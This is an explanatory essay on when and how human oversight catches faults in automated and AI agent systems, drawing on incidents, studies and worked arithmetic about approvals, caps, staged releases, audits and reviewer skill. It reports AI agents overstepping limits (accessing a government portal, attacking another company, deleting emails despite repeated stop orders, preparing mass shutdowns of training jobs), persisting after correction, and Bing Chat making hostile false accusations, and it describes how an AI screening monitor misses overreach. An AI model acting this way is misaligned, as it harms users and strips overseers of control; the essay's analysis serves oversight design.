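| Incident | Fault begins | First known sign | Someone recognises the problem | Correction or response | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Software installation from 27 July 2012 | 8:01 a.m., 1 August: automatic emails | 9:30 a.m.: staff see unusual positions | About 10:15 a.m.: the wrong orders stop | Loss of more than $460 million |
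| Robodebt | 2015 | 2014: lawyers question the method | March 2017: a tribunal member rejects it | November 2019: government stops relying on averaging alone | About A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts |
| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | – | August: OpenAI learns of the access | 10 September: OpenAI tells the government | Agents accessed a government portal |
| Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | By 16 July: Hugging Face discloses an attack | 20 July: OpenAI traces it to its agents | 20 July: OpenAI moves to contain the agents | Attack on another company, involving about 700 agents |

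For 89 minutes, nobody at Knight noticed the emails that gave the first sign of a problem. The four million wrong trades all came in the next 45 minutes, when staff could see that something was wrong but couldn't find the cause or stop the orders. Knight could have prevented the loss by reading the emails, or reduced it by disconnecting the system as soon as the positions appeared.

With Robodebt, most of the delay came after people had recognised the problem. The government stopped relying on averaging alone 32 months after the tribunal's first ruling and about five years after the lawyers' warning.

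OpenAI's delay in the Hugging Face incident was mainly in noticing that its agents were responsible. It moved to contain them on the day it traced the attack to them, nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face made it public. Once the attack was public, the missing information was whose agents were responsible, and an alarm at Hugging Face couldn't have provided that.

An organisation that doesn't distinguish between these delays may fix the wrong part. A better stop button would not have helped OpenAI on 12 July, because the company didn't know it needed one. More monitoring would have given the Australian government further evidence of a problem it was already failing to act on.

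Sometimes the overseer acts at once but the system doesn't respond. Huang describes a researcher at Meta who saw an AI agent deleting her emails and repeatedly told it from her phone to stop. The agent carried on until she shut down the process. Even when the overseer stops the system, much of the damage may remain. In 2024, computers were still unusable after CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty update.

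Warning signs are also often ignored in failures too small to make the news. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed attempts by teams of AI agents to complete a task in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. The error typically occurred in the first fifth of the attempt, but its effect became visible much later. In 72% of the attempts, the record contained evidence of the error before the task failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it.

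In one example, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some files were. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then waited 81 turns for a reply. Two earlier observations contained the evidence it needed to see its mistake. These cases provide little evidence about human overseers, since only agents took part and an AI model did the classification. But a person checking on that agent after ten turns could have prevented most of the wait.

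### What incident records leave out

People investigate incidents because they were large. Suppose 100 brokers made Knight's mistake, and 99 read the emails and repaired the server before the market opened. The public would hear only about the other one and might conclude that warning emails don't work. The failed attempts that Wang and colleagues studied have the same limitation, because attempts in which agents noticed the evidence and recovered may have succeeded and so never entered the sample.

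Cases where late feedback led to little harm are just as hard to find. A refund program could overpay each customer by one cent for two years without anyone opening an inquiry. Public incidents therefore can't show how often a long delay leads to a large loss, even if every large loss among them followed a long delay.

Hindsight also makes warning signs look clearer than they were. An investigator who knows that Power Peg caused the loss can easily find the 97 emails that mentioned it. Staff at Knight didn't know which messages would matter, and if most automatic messages were harmless, ignoring them may have seemed reasonable. Counting ignored signs after a disaster therefore exaggerates how easy it would have been to prevent, though this doesn't excuse the lack of a proper alert.

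Speed also complicates comparisons between incidents. A fast system does more damage per minute and leaves people less time to understand it, so speed can produce both late feedback and large harm. In 45 minutes, a trader who placed ten wrong orders a minute by hand would place 450, while Knight's system made four million trades. The delay would be the same, so it can't explain the difference in size. Robodebt is a useful comparison because its decisions took effect over weeks and months. The government had many chances to intervene, but the harm still became enormous because it didn't take them.

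Some organisations record problems they catch early. Anthropic describes a session in which Claude tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 parts of a computing system and had prepared deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. Companies choose their successes for product announcements, so we can't tell from such accounts how many dangerous commands got through.

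A better record would list every fault in one system, however small, with the harm it did and the times when it began, when somebody noticed it and when a correction took effect. The refund shop could keep such a log for a year and compare faults that affected the same number of payments per hour. If the faults that staff corrected within a day cost much less than those that ran for a week, differences in how quickly the faults affected payments couldn't explain the gap.

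## Choosing when the overseer's feedback takes effect

An organisation can limit the harm from a fault by correcting it sooner or by restricting what the system can do in the meantime. At Knight Capital, for example, a $2 million limit that blocked new orders would have limited the harm even if nobody had read the warning emails. Each method takes time or attention or loses business, and each works only for certain faults.

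### Approving a plan

An agent can list its planned steps, and the user can edit or reject them before the agent acts. Changing a line in a plan is much easier than recovering a payment. But a user can approve a sensible plan that the agent then carries out badly.

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked on six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, with an agent built on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could confirm or change each action, some could do both, and the rest neither.

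Three of the agent's plans were correct and three were faulty. Editing improved only one of the faulty plans. That plan put two currency exchanges into a single step, so the agent carried out only one. No one who had to accept this plan got the right result, while 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did. Editing made all three correct plans worse on average. When the task was to set some alarms and nobody checked the steps, the success rate was 95% without editing and 75% with it.

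Many participants couldn't tell which plans were faulty. Among those who had no chance to edit, at most 21% distrusted any given faulty plan.

Confirming each step clearly helped in one task, planning a trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Success rose from 6% to 23% when people could confirm each step of the unedited plan. Across all six tasks, people who could both edit the plan and confirm each step succeeded 56% of the time and reported a heavier workload than people who could do neither, who succeeded 54% of the time.

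Current agents make fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5 did, so users have fewer errors to fix in a plan but can still do just as much damage by changing it. Plan approval is probably most useful when the agent has misunderstood what the user wants, because the user knows that better than the agent does. For example, a manager may not notice a technical error in a refund plan, but she will notice that it uses the list price when she wanted a different one.

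### Checkpoints and interruptions

At a checkpoint, the agent stops and the user checks the work so far. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people supervise agents that asked for confirmation only at the end. When the result was wrong, people usually went through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from there. The researchers then built a model that places checkpoints to minimise the expected total time.

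In a simplified example, a task has ten steps of 20 seconds each, and a check halfway through takes 15 seconds. If the agent makes a mistake in the first half, the check saves 100 seconds by sparing it from doing the last five steps twice. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time makes such a mistake in 41% of runs, so the check saves 41 seconds on average and is worth making. At 99% per step, the check saves only about five seconds on average, which is less than the 15 seconds it takes.

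Zhou and colleagues tested their model with 48 people and simulated agents. Checkpoints cut the average task time by about 14%, from 265 to 229 seconds. They reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late, because there was little left to redo. Six of each participant's seven tasks contained an error, so the savings would be smaller with a more reliable agent.

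An early check helps only if the fault is already visible. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, about two thirds of the run typically passed between the error and its first symptom. But in 32 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the error from the moment it occurred. A user at an early checkpoint should therefore compare the agent's claims with that evidence, as well as asking whether the work looks right.

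Zhou and colleagues counted only time, although booking the wrong flight also costs money and a deleted file may be impossible to recover. They suggest that future systems could require a checkpoint before every high-stakes action, however accurate the agent is.

The user can also watch the agent and interrupt when something looks wrong. This adds no scheduled pauses, but the user has to decide when to look. Six of the eight people in the first study said they were still unsure when to check, even though they could take control. Stopping an agent halfway can do harm, for example if it has cancelled one booking but not yet made the next. A stop command should cover queued actions and other copies of the agent, and the user needs a list of what the agent has already done.

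### Asking only about consequential actions

Many organisations require approval only for certain kinds of action, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Asking about everything would be safer if people had unlimited attention, but it can cause approval fatigue. Asking selectively catches more harmful actions if

share of harmful actions selected × detection rate with few requests > detection rate with many requests.

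Suppose an agent takes 100 actions. If the user reviews them all and refuses dangerous ones at the rates in Anthropic's test, 17% in the first half and 5% in the second, the user catches an average of 11% of the dangerous actions. If the user reviews only ten actions and still catches 17% of the dangerous ones among them, selective approval catches more overall as long as those ten include at least 65% of all the dangerous actions.

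However, people may not become more careful when they get fewer requests. Yan's participants blocked less of the agent's overreach after setting rules that reduced the number of requests. Even 17% is far too low to rely on for an action that could ruin a company.

Consequential actions are also hard to define. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that a single click can be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation, and that even a short delay can make an action unsafe because the screen may change after the agent has checked it. An approval can go out of date in the same way, so Hossain and colleagues tie each approval to the exact tool, file and recipient that the person saw, and require a new check if any of these changes.

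Users may also loosen the rules to avoid interruptions. Anthropic found that by June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed practically any command.

### Letting software choose what a person sees

An organisation can have software screen each request instead of relying on a fixed list. In Anthropic's auto mode, actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead at once, and so do edits within the user's project, because the user can review them in the version history. An AI model checks everything else in two stages. It first makes a quick decision, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it decides to block, it reconsiders the action more carefully.

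The model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. When the model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the decision returns to the user.

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions, and misses on 52 real cases of overreach.

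| Screening | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick decision and careful review | 0.4% | 17% |

Careful review removes most of the false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are harmful, and the shop sends every blocked action to a clerk. She would see about 48 requests with both stages, one in six of them harmful, and about 860 with the quick decision alone, one in 92 of them harmful. Wolfe's experiments suggest that she would search more carefully when harmful requests were more common. But with both stages, she would never see the one or two harmful actions that the software missed.

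In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, someone who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The user could probably have said in a second whether they agreed.

Hossain and colleagues also let their file-tracking software block any action that would break the user's rules, or that its records were too incomplete to check. With one agent, this reduced the unsafe effects that actually occurred from 43.3% to 5.0%, but the agent completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks.

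Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes than those who don't, although the more productive teams may have been quicker to adopt it. The company still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Caps and waiting periods

A cap limits how much a system can do in a given time, whether or not anyone has noticed a fault. If the refund shop finds errors only in its monthly accounts and wants to lose no more than $6,000 to any one fault, it can afford to lose $200 a day. It can't cap overpayments directly, because it doesn't know which refunds are wrong. To be certain of staying within $200, it would have to cap total automatic refunds at that amount, which would halt the program after two or three customers each day. If the shop checked its accounts every week, it could afford to lose about $860 a day, so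 it may do better to shorten the delay than to tighten the cap.

Caps fail when they limit the wrong quantity, such as the number of actions when a single action can do all the damage. A cap on each agent doesn't limit the total, so ten copies of an agent with a $100 limit can together spend $1,000. Staff may also raise a cap for a busy week and forget to lower it.

A waiting period is the time between a system's decision to act and the action taking effect. For example, a company might keep a deleted account for 30 days or hold large payments overnight. The action goes ahead unless someone objects, so the wait helps only if someone checks. If a clerk has a 30% chance of catching a wrong payment at each daily check, 70% of wrong payments remain uncaught after one check, 34% after three and 8% after seven. The extra days don't help if she misses the same errors every time.

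Telling the person affected by an action can make the wait more useful. A customer warned that her account will close on Friday is more likely to spot a mistake than a clerk who doesn't know her. However, waiting also delays correct actions.

The case for caps and waiting periods is based more on this kind of arithmetic, and on incidents such as Knight's, than on trials with AI agents.

### Releasing a change in stages

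In a staged release, a company gives a change to a small group of users first and extends it if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a company with a million accounts releases a change to 1% of them, then 10%, then all. If a fault becomes visible after an hour and the first stage lasts longer than that, only 10,000 accounts are exposed. If the fault takes three hours to appear and the stages are an hour apart, the change reaches 100,000 accounts after one hour and all one million after two, an hour before anyone can detect the fault.

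The table shows how many accounts a fault reaches with longer stages, if the company stops the release as soon as the fault appears.

| Length of each stage | Fault appears after 1 hour | After 3 hours | After 10 hours | Time until everyone has the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 4 hours |
| 4 hours | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 8 hours |
| 12 hours | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 24 hours |

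The first stage therefore has to last longer than the time the fault takes to appear plus the time people need to respond. Automatic reversal can shorten the response by using software that monitors a measure such as complaints and restores the old version if the measure gets too high. If 1% of customers normally complain, a group of 10,000 will produce about 100 complaints, give or take ten. A threshold of 130 would seldom cause a false alarm, but it would usually miss a fault that raised complaints to about 120. It would also miss the refund program's fault, because customers don't complain about receiving too much money.

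A small first group can also miss rare faults. A fault that affects one account in 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing among the first 10,000. A staged release therefore gives little protection against a fault that severely harms a few accounts.

A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike shows the value of releasing updates in stages. On 19 July 2024, the company sent the update to Windows computers running its Falcon software, and those that loaded it crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's estimate.

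According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review* (2024), the update contained new instructions for detecting attacks. Some of its data was invalid, but a bug in CrowdStrike's checking program let the update pass. The company trusted this check, partly because earlier updates of the same type had worked. Customers could already choose to stay a version or two behind on the Falcon software itself, but that choice didn't apply to detection updates, which went to all customers at once.

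This fault was well suited to a staged release because it appeared almost immediately. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of those 8.5 million devices and waited for reports, about 85,000 would have crashed. After the incident, the company promised to release detection updates in stages, starting with a small test group, and to give customers more control over when they received them.

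Withdrawing the update protected computers that hadn't yet received it but didn't repair the others. Many of those couldn't start properly to download a correction, so staff had to fix them by hand. Automatic reversal would have had the same limitation, so the size of the first group to receive an update matters even if reversal is instant.

### Undoing what a system has done

To make actions reversible, an organisation can keep old versions of files, records of every change and copies of deleted data. It has to keep them for longer than it takes someone to find a fault, because a backup kept for 30 days can't help undo a fault found 90 days after it occurred.

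Returning an agent to an earlier state often fails to solve the problem. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to assess 95 failed runs and judged that this would have been enough in 35. In 56, they judged that the agent would have repeated the fault because it lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop. They did not rerun the agents to test these judgements.

Restoring an agent to an earlier point can even cause new harm. If the agent has made a payment since that point, it may no longer have any record of the payment and may pay again. Ordinary programs prevent this by giving each request a fixed identifier, so the bank can reject a duplicate. But an agent may write the second request differently, so the identifiers may not match. A shop that uses an agent to issue refunds can avoid this by keeping its own list of refunded orders, outside the agent's memory, and checking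 it before every payment.

### Matching the method to the fault

When feedback should take effect depends on whether the organisation can reverse the action, how fast harm builds up, and how long a fault takes to become visible. If the organisation can repair or absorb the harm that builds up before a correction takes effect, it can let the system run and review the results. Otherwise, it has to step in before the system acts, slow the build-up of harm, or correct faults sooner.

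| Situation | Example | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may misunderstand the goal | "Refund the price" could mean either of two prices | Approve the plan |
| The action is irreversible, but a person could see the fault beforehand | An email to every customer | Approve that action |
| The action is irreversible, and the fault may come to light within days | Deletion of an account | Waiting period, with a notice to the customer |
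| The fault shows only in the results | A new refund rule | Staged release, with a first stage longer than the fault takes to appear |
| Harm builds up faster than people can respond | Automated trading | A cap that the system enforces, with an automatic stop |
| Harm is slow and reversible | Edits to a draft | Checkpoints or later review, with undo |

Organisations often need to combine these methods. For instance, a new refund rule could apply to 1% of customers first, with a cap on the size of each refund and a day's wait before any large payment.

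An agent's authority can also grow in stages. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends expanding it only where there is evidence that people can detect the agent's failures, recover safely and keep control. The shop could let an agent issue refunds of up to $20, monitor a sample of them for longer than errors usually take to appear, and only then raise the limit to $100.

### When waiting does more harm

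All these methods slow down correct actions as well as faulty ones, and sometimes the delay does more harm than the fault would have done. In March 2017, Microsoft released an update that closed a security hole in Windows. On 12 May, 59 days later, the WannaCry attack used that hole to lock computers around the world. *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* (UK National Audit Office, 2017) found that the attack had disrupted at least 34% of NHS trusts in England. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that the true number was over 19,000. The health service had received warnings in March and April to install the update, but the organisations with infected computers hadn't updated Windows or were running versions that Microsoft no longer supported.

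Delaying a change is worthwhile only while the delay is likely to reveal a problem. A hospital has good reason to test an update first, since a faulty one could disable its equipment, as CrowdStrike's did in some hospitals in 2024. But that fault appeared within minutes. A hospital that had tested Microsoft's 2017 update on a few computers for a day before installing it everywhere would have been protected against most faults of that kind and still been ready for WannaCry weeks before the attack.

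If even an hour's delay is dangerous, it may be better to act first, provided the action is reversible. A bank that suspects fraud can block a card at once and ask the customer afterwards, because waiting for a person to approve the block would give a thief time to empty the account. If the suspicion is wrong, the customer has an embarrassing moment at the till and the bank unblocks the card.

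## Keeping the overseer's feedback strong

Approval gates and waiting periods give an overseer time to step in, but she still has to find the fault and make a correction that works. Researchers have tested several ways to help people do both, though mostly in fact-checking, airport security and medicine rather than in supervising AI agents.

### Systems that report difficulty

Norman wanted automation to alert people when it was compensating for a problem. A designer can often arrange this by measuring how much of the system's capacity is in use and triggering a warning while some is still left. A refund program could list the payments it retried that day, even if they all eventually went through. The evidence that such reports help comes mainly from his aircraft cases rather than from trials.

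In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested reports of uncertainty from an AI fact-checker, using 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. They ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. The fact-checker's confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with this verdict, so 45 out of 50 meant 90%.

The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. That figure may slightly overstate the gain, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold after seeing which thresholds worked best on the same sentences.

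These figures imply that the fact-checker made about 236 errors. About 125 of them were in sentences it was confident about, so no person would have seen them. A report of uncertainty can help an overseer decide where to look first, but she needs another way to find the system's confident errors.

### Evidence in place of a verdict

Jain and colleagues then gave people different parts of the fact-checker's output to help with the difficult sentences. Each of the ten versions of the task had about 72 participants. The most useful version showed search results and short quotes from web pages, without the AI's reasoning or verdict. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, these participants were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5%, a difference that chance could explain.

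Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, even though the display had warned them in several places that it could mislead them. Overall, the help did not reliably improve accuracy. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind similarly cautions that people given a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant.

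Showing two AI arguments for opposite verdicts didn't mislead people, but it didn't help them either. They may simply have ignored both.

The benefit of the quotes on difficult sentences was no longer detectable once people had more experience. In a later round with the same pool of participants, unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, although weaker participants may also have dropped out. In that round, the fullest display, which included the AI's verdict and confidence, made people less accurate. An organisation that tests a display on new staff should test it again a few months later.

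For the refund clerk, useful evidence would be the price on the receipt beside the amount paid. If the agent only says it checked the amount, she has nothing to compare. The evidence also has to be short, because people in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues missed small but consequential errors when they had to find them in a long record of the agent's steps.

### Judging before seeing the answer

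People who see a system's answer first are more likely to agree with it. Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest that overseers record their own view before the system shows its recommendation. They report no test of this with AI agents, but Jain and colleagues cite earlier research on AI advice by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), which found that making one's own decision first can reduce over-reliance. The nurses who read out their calculations gave the colleague checking them an answer before that colleague had worked one out.

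Judging first takes time, because the overseer has to do the work the system was supposed to save. The shop could do it for only a sample of refunds. Each day, the clerk would calculate 20 refunds from the receipts before seeing what the program proposed to pay.

The clerk's answers from before and after she sees the program's figure would also help to explain her mistakes. Suppose the program gets 100 of the sampled refunds wrong over several months. She works out the right amount for 90 of them on her own, but rejects only 60 after seeing the program's figure. She knows the refund rules well enough that more training in them would do little good. Seeing the program's figure is leading her to abandon correct answers, so the shop should change how or when she sees it.

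This is harder when nobody can produce a full answer alone, as with a long computer program. A reviewer can still list what the program must do, and how to test it, before reading the agent's account. Such a list might have helped the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* whose checks were too generic to expose the defect.

### Planted errors with immediate results

Airport screeners hardly ever see a real bomb, so their ordinary work would give them almost no feedback on whether they could find one. Many airports use Threat Image Projection, which adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes how a message tells screeners when they have found a planted threat, missed one, or raised an alarm over a bag without one. The system also makes threats seem less rare,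 gives screeners practice and measures how many they find.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among L-like shapes. The 250 ordinary screens came without feedback, and only 10% of them contained a T. Adding 50 screens with immediate feedback helped students find more of the Ts on the ordinary screens, without more false alarms. Whether the extra screens came together or at random moments made no detectable difference.

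In a later experiment with eye tracking, students found 75.6% of the real targets when the researchers planted extra ones and 68.0% when they didn't, a modest improvement.

The results also depended on which targets the researchers planted. When students had to look for both Ts and Os, but every planted target was a T, they got better at finding Ts and no better at finding Os. The eye tracking suggested that this was because planted targets drew people's eyes towards similar shapes. Planted targets helped even without feedback, apparently because they made that type of target seem more common. With feedback, people also got somewhat better at finding the type that the researchers planted less often.

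A clerk who regularly finds planted $20 overpayments may get no better at noticing a refund to the wrong account. The shop needs to plant each kind of error it wants her to find, and its software has to cancel every planted payment before any money leaves.

Becker and colleagues also describe remedies that have failed to eliminate the rare-target effect, including forcing people to wait before they answer. This gives little reason to expect that software would help by disabling the "approve" button for a few seconds. They cite research in which screeners detected more threats at airports with planted threats than at airports without them, but the airports may have differed in other ways, and detailed US performance data are secret.

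### What a test with planted errors can measure

Suppose a reviewer catches 35 of 50 planted errors. Her measured detection rate is 70%, but because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance, runs from about 56% to 81%. The average time to detection is T(1/p − 1/2), where T is the time between reviews and p is the detection rate. With hourly reviews, that is 0.93 hours at 70%, 1.3 hours at 56% and 0.7 hours at 81%. If the fault causes 100 wrong payments an hour, the reviewer will on average let through about 70 to 130 before she finds it.

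A larger test narrows this range. If she caught 140 of 200 planted errors, the interval for her detection rate would be about 63% to 76%, and the average time to detection would be between 0.8 and 1.1 hours.

The test must also count false alarms. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend a standard measure called d′ (pronounced "d prime"), which takes them into account:

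d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of correct work has a d′ of 2.17. A second reviewer who catches 90% of errors but wrongly rejects 30% of correct work has a d′ of 1.81. The second reviewer catches more errors because she rejects more of everything, but she is worse at telling good work from bad.

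Planted errors can make a reviewer look better than she is, because people can only plant errors they have thought of. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes an attempt to test AI reviewers by planting 100 errors in research papers. The AI models found these so easily that the test was useless. To make harder ones, the researchers had to delete important text, such as the sentence explaining how a study had calculated its main measure. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which planted errors of three levels of severity, acknowledges that these may not match naturally occurring errors.

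Practice adds to the problem, because reviewers learn what planted errors look like. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of familiar errors but only 20% of unfamiliar ones, and half of all real faults are unfamiliar. If she were tested only on familiar errors, her average time to detection would appear to be 0.6 hours. For real faults, it would be about 2.6 hours, even if each review gave her an independent chance of finding the fault.

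The shop can reduce this bias by keeping some kinds of error out of the practice set and using each of them in only one test. Faults that customers or auditors found after a review are good candidates, since at least one reviewer has already missed them. The shop should report results for familiar and unfamiliar errors separately, because a combined average would hide how often reviewers miss the unfamiliar ones.

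### Random audits

Auditing a random sample of actions can find faults that nobody thought to plant. If 1% of actions are faulty, the chance that a sample of n actions contains no faulty ones is 0.99ⁿ, so a sample of 299 has just over a 95% chance of including at least one.

The auditor also has to recognise the fault when she sees it. If she catches 70% of faulty actions, only 0.7% of all actions would produce a finding, so she needs a sample of 427 for the same 95% chance.

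Common faults can be found with much smaller samples. In the original refund example, 50 of 200 daily refunds were wrong. A random sample of 11 would have had about a 95% chance of catching at least one, provided someone compared each refund with its receipt. The shop could have found the fault on the first day instead of waiting for the monthly accounts. But random audits are a poor way to look for rare disasters. If only one refund in 10,000 were wrong, the shop would need to sample almost 30,000 refunds for the same chance of catching one.

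A system can pass an audit and still produce many faults. If an auditor who never misses a fault checks 299 actions and finds none, the fault rate is probably below 1%. A system that takes a million actions a month could still produce thousands of faults in that time.

Choosing the sample at random also makes review harder to evade. *Queue & AI* (2026) warns that a fixed review threshold becomes a liability against attackers, who can stay just below it. If the shop reviews every refund over $100, a fraudster will ask for $99. The shop could keep reviewing all the large refunds and add a random share of the small ones.

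Olken's study of road projects is still the best test of whether audits reduce harm, although the government promised to audit every project in the test group rather than a sample. For AI systems, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies examine random samples of the research work that AI does for them. They would record how serious each defect was and whether someone found it during review, after review or only once the work was in use. Over time, this record would show how strong the reviews are and how late people find the defects that reviews miss.

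### A second reviewer

Asking several people usually helps, but less than it would if their mistakes were independent. In the study by Jain and colleagues, individuals without AI help were right 75.1% of the time on the full set, and the majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time, with an average of 5.5 people judging each sentence. If five people were each right 75% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority verdict would be right about 90% of the time. Many sentences therefore seem to have misled several people at once.

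Majority voting is also a poor rule when a missed fault is much worse than a false alarm. Suppose two reviewers each catch 70% of faults and wrongly reject 5% of good work, and their errors are independent. If either can stop an action, together they catch 91% of faults and reject almost 10% of good work. If both must object to stop it, they catch only 49% of faults.

The evidence is mixed on whether a second reviewer helps catch rare faults. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which a second searcher reduced the rare-target effect and another in which it didn't, and they note that paying two people to search everything may cost too much. The nurses' experience suggests that an organisation should at least keep the second reviewer from seeing the first one's answer.

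### AI tools that look for faults

An AI tool can read far more of an agent's work than a person can. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of published research papers. Several were impressed that the AI reviewers had read the papers' code, which they thought a human reviewer would not have done. One scientist judged an AI reviewer's criticism correct but admitted not reading all the code, so the authors might have dealt with the problem elsewhere.

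The tool helped that scientist most where its claims were hardest to check. A tool can make checking easier by pointing to a specific line or supplying a test that fails. The refund clerk could verify "order 4182 paid $100, receipt shows $80" in seconds, but "the discount logic appears unsound" might take her all afternoon.

Before relying on such a tool, an organisation should measure how many faults it misses and how many of its warnings are false. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a different test for each. To measure false warnings, people examined all 316 possible mistakes that an AI checker had reported in 60 papers and decided which were real. Those reports could not show which mistakes the checker had missed, so the researchers also planted 90 mistakes in 15 papers and ran the checker three times on each paper to see how many it found.

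Combining people with an AI doesn't always improve on the AI alone. Jain and colleagues cite a study of CriticGPT, an AI model that points out errors in other models' answers. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone. But in their own trial, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, higher than for the AI or people alone, when people given quotes judged the difficult sentences by majority vote and the AI judged the rest.

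Gan and Gan suggest testing the person alone, the tool alone and both together. In their numerical illustration, reviewers alone catch 50% of errors while wrongly rejecting 5% of good work. At the same false-alarm rate, the tool alone would catch about 80%, and someone who combined both sources of evidence perfectly would catch 91%. If reviewers with the tool caught only 80%, they would add nothing to it, perhaps because they accepted whatever it reported. An organisation that hadn't tested the tool alone wouldn't notice this, because the team would still catch many more errors than the reviewers alone.

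### Rotation and practice without automation

People who rely on a checking tool may gradually lose the ability to work without it. Gan and Gan discuss a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. After clinics introduced AI to help find them, doctors working without it found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before. The study observed ordinary practice rather than assigning doctors to use AI, so differences between patients or in the doctors' effort could explain some of the decline.

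Recent practice seems to matter more than long experience. Gan and Gan also cite a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, in which recent flying predicted manual landing performance better than total flight experience did. They caution that no existing study isolates how a change in practice affects people's later ability to detect errors.

Their model shows why an organisation might let this ability fade even when it bears the full cost of errors. Human skill adds little while an excellent checking tool is working, so the organisation stops paying for practice. In their illustration, an organisation with the best tool catches 99.3% of errors while the tool works but only 21.5% when it first fails. An organisation with a weaker tool catches 86.8% and then 75.0%. These figures come from assumptions rather than measurements, and the gap shrinks to six percentage points after ten periods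 of retraining.

Retraining after a failure can't improve the decisions people make before it takes effect. If staff lose 10% of their skill each month and retraining takes four months to help, they must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.37 times, the skill the work requires to have enough throughout that time. An organisation that starts with less could temporarily accept more false alarms. In the illustration, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases detection at the start of the failure from 21.5% to about 51%.

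Some professions require regular practice. In the United States, reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every three months to keep an active licence, and those who fall short must complete 40 supervised hours before they resume. Airline pilots need at least three take-offs and landings within 90 days. Gan and Gan similarly propose that people who check automated work should do a minimum amount of checking unaided, take a regular test, and work under supervision if they fall below the minimum. The refund clerk's daily sample of 20 calculations could count as practice, and errors planted in it could provide the test.

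There is less evidence about how often overseers should rotate. The EU lets airport screeners examine X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, but *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that researchers know little about how screeners' performance changes over time. Mitchell and colleagues recommend moving people between tasks, or between working with and without AI. An overseer who takes over in the middle of a long task will know less about what the agent has done, so it is probably better to change overseers between tasks or allow time for a handover.

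### Checking that a correction lasts

An overseer can find a fault and still fail to change what the system does next. In 25 of the 42 failed interventions in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, the system continued with its mistake or made it worse after the user objected. When a journalist questioned Bing Chat about its earlier errors, its replies became hostile and included more false accusations against him.

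An apology and a corrected answer are weak evidence that an AI agent won't repeat a mistake. Suppose a clerk tells an agent that it refunded a customer $20 too much, and the agent agrees and corrects the amount. The agent may have changed only that refund, not how it calculates later ones. The correction may also be lost when a new session begins, or other copies of the agent may never receive it.

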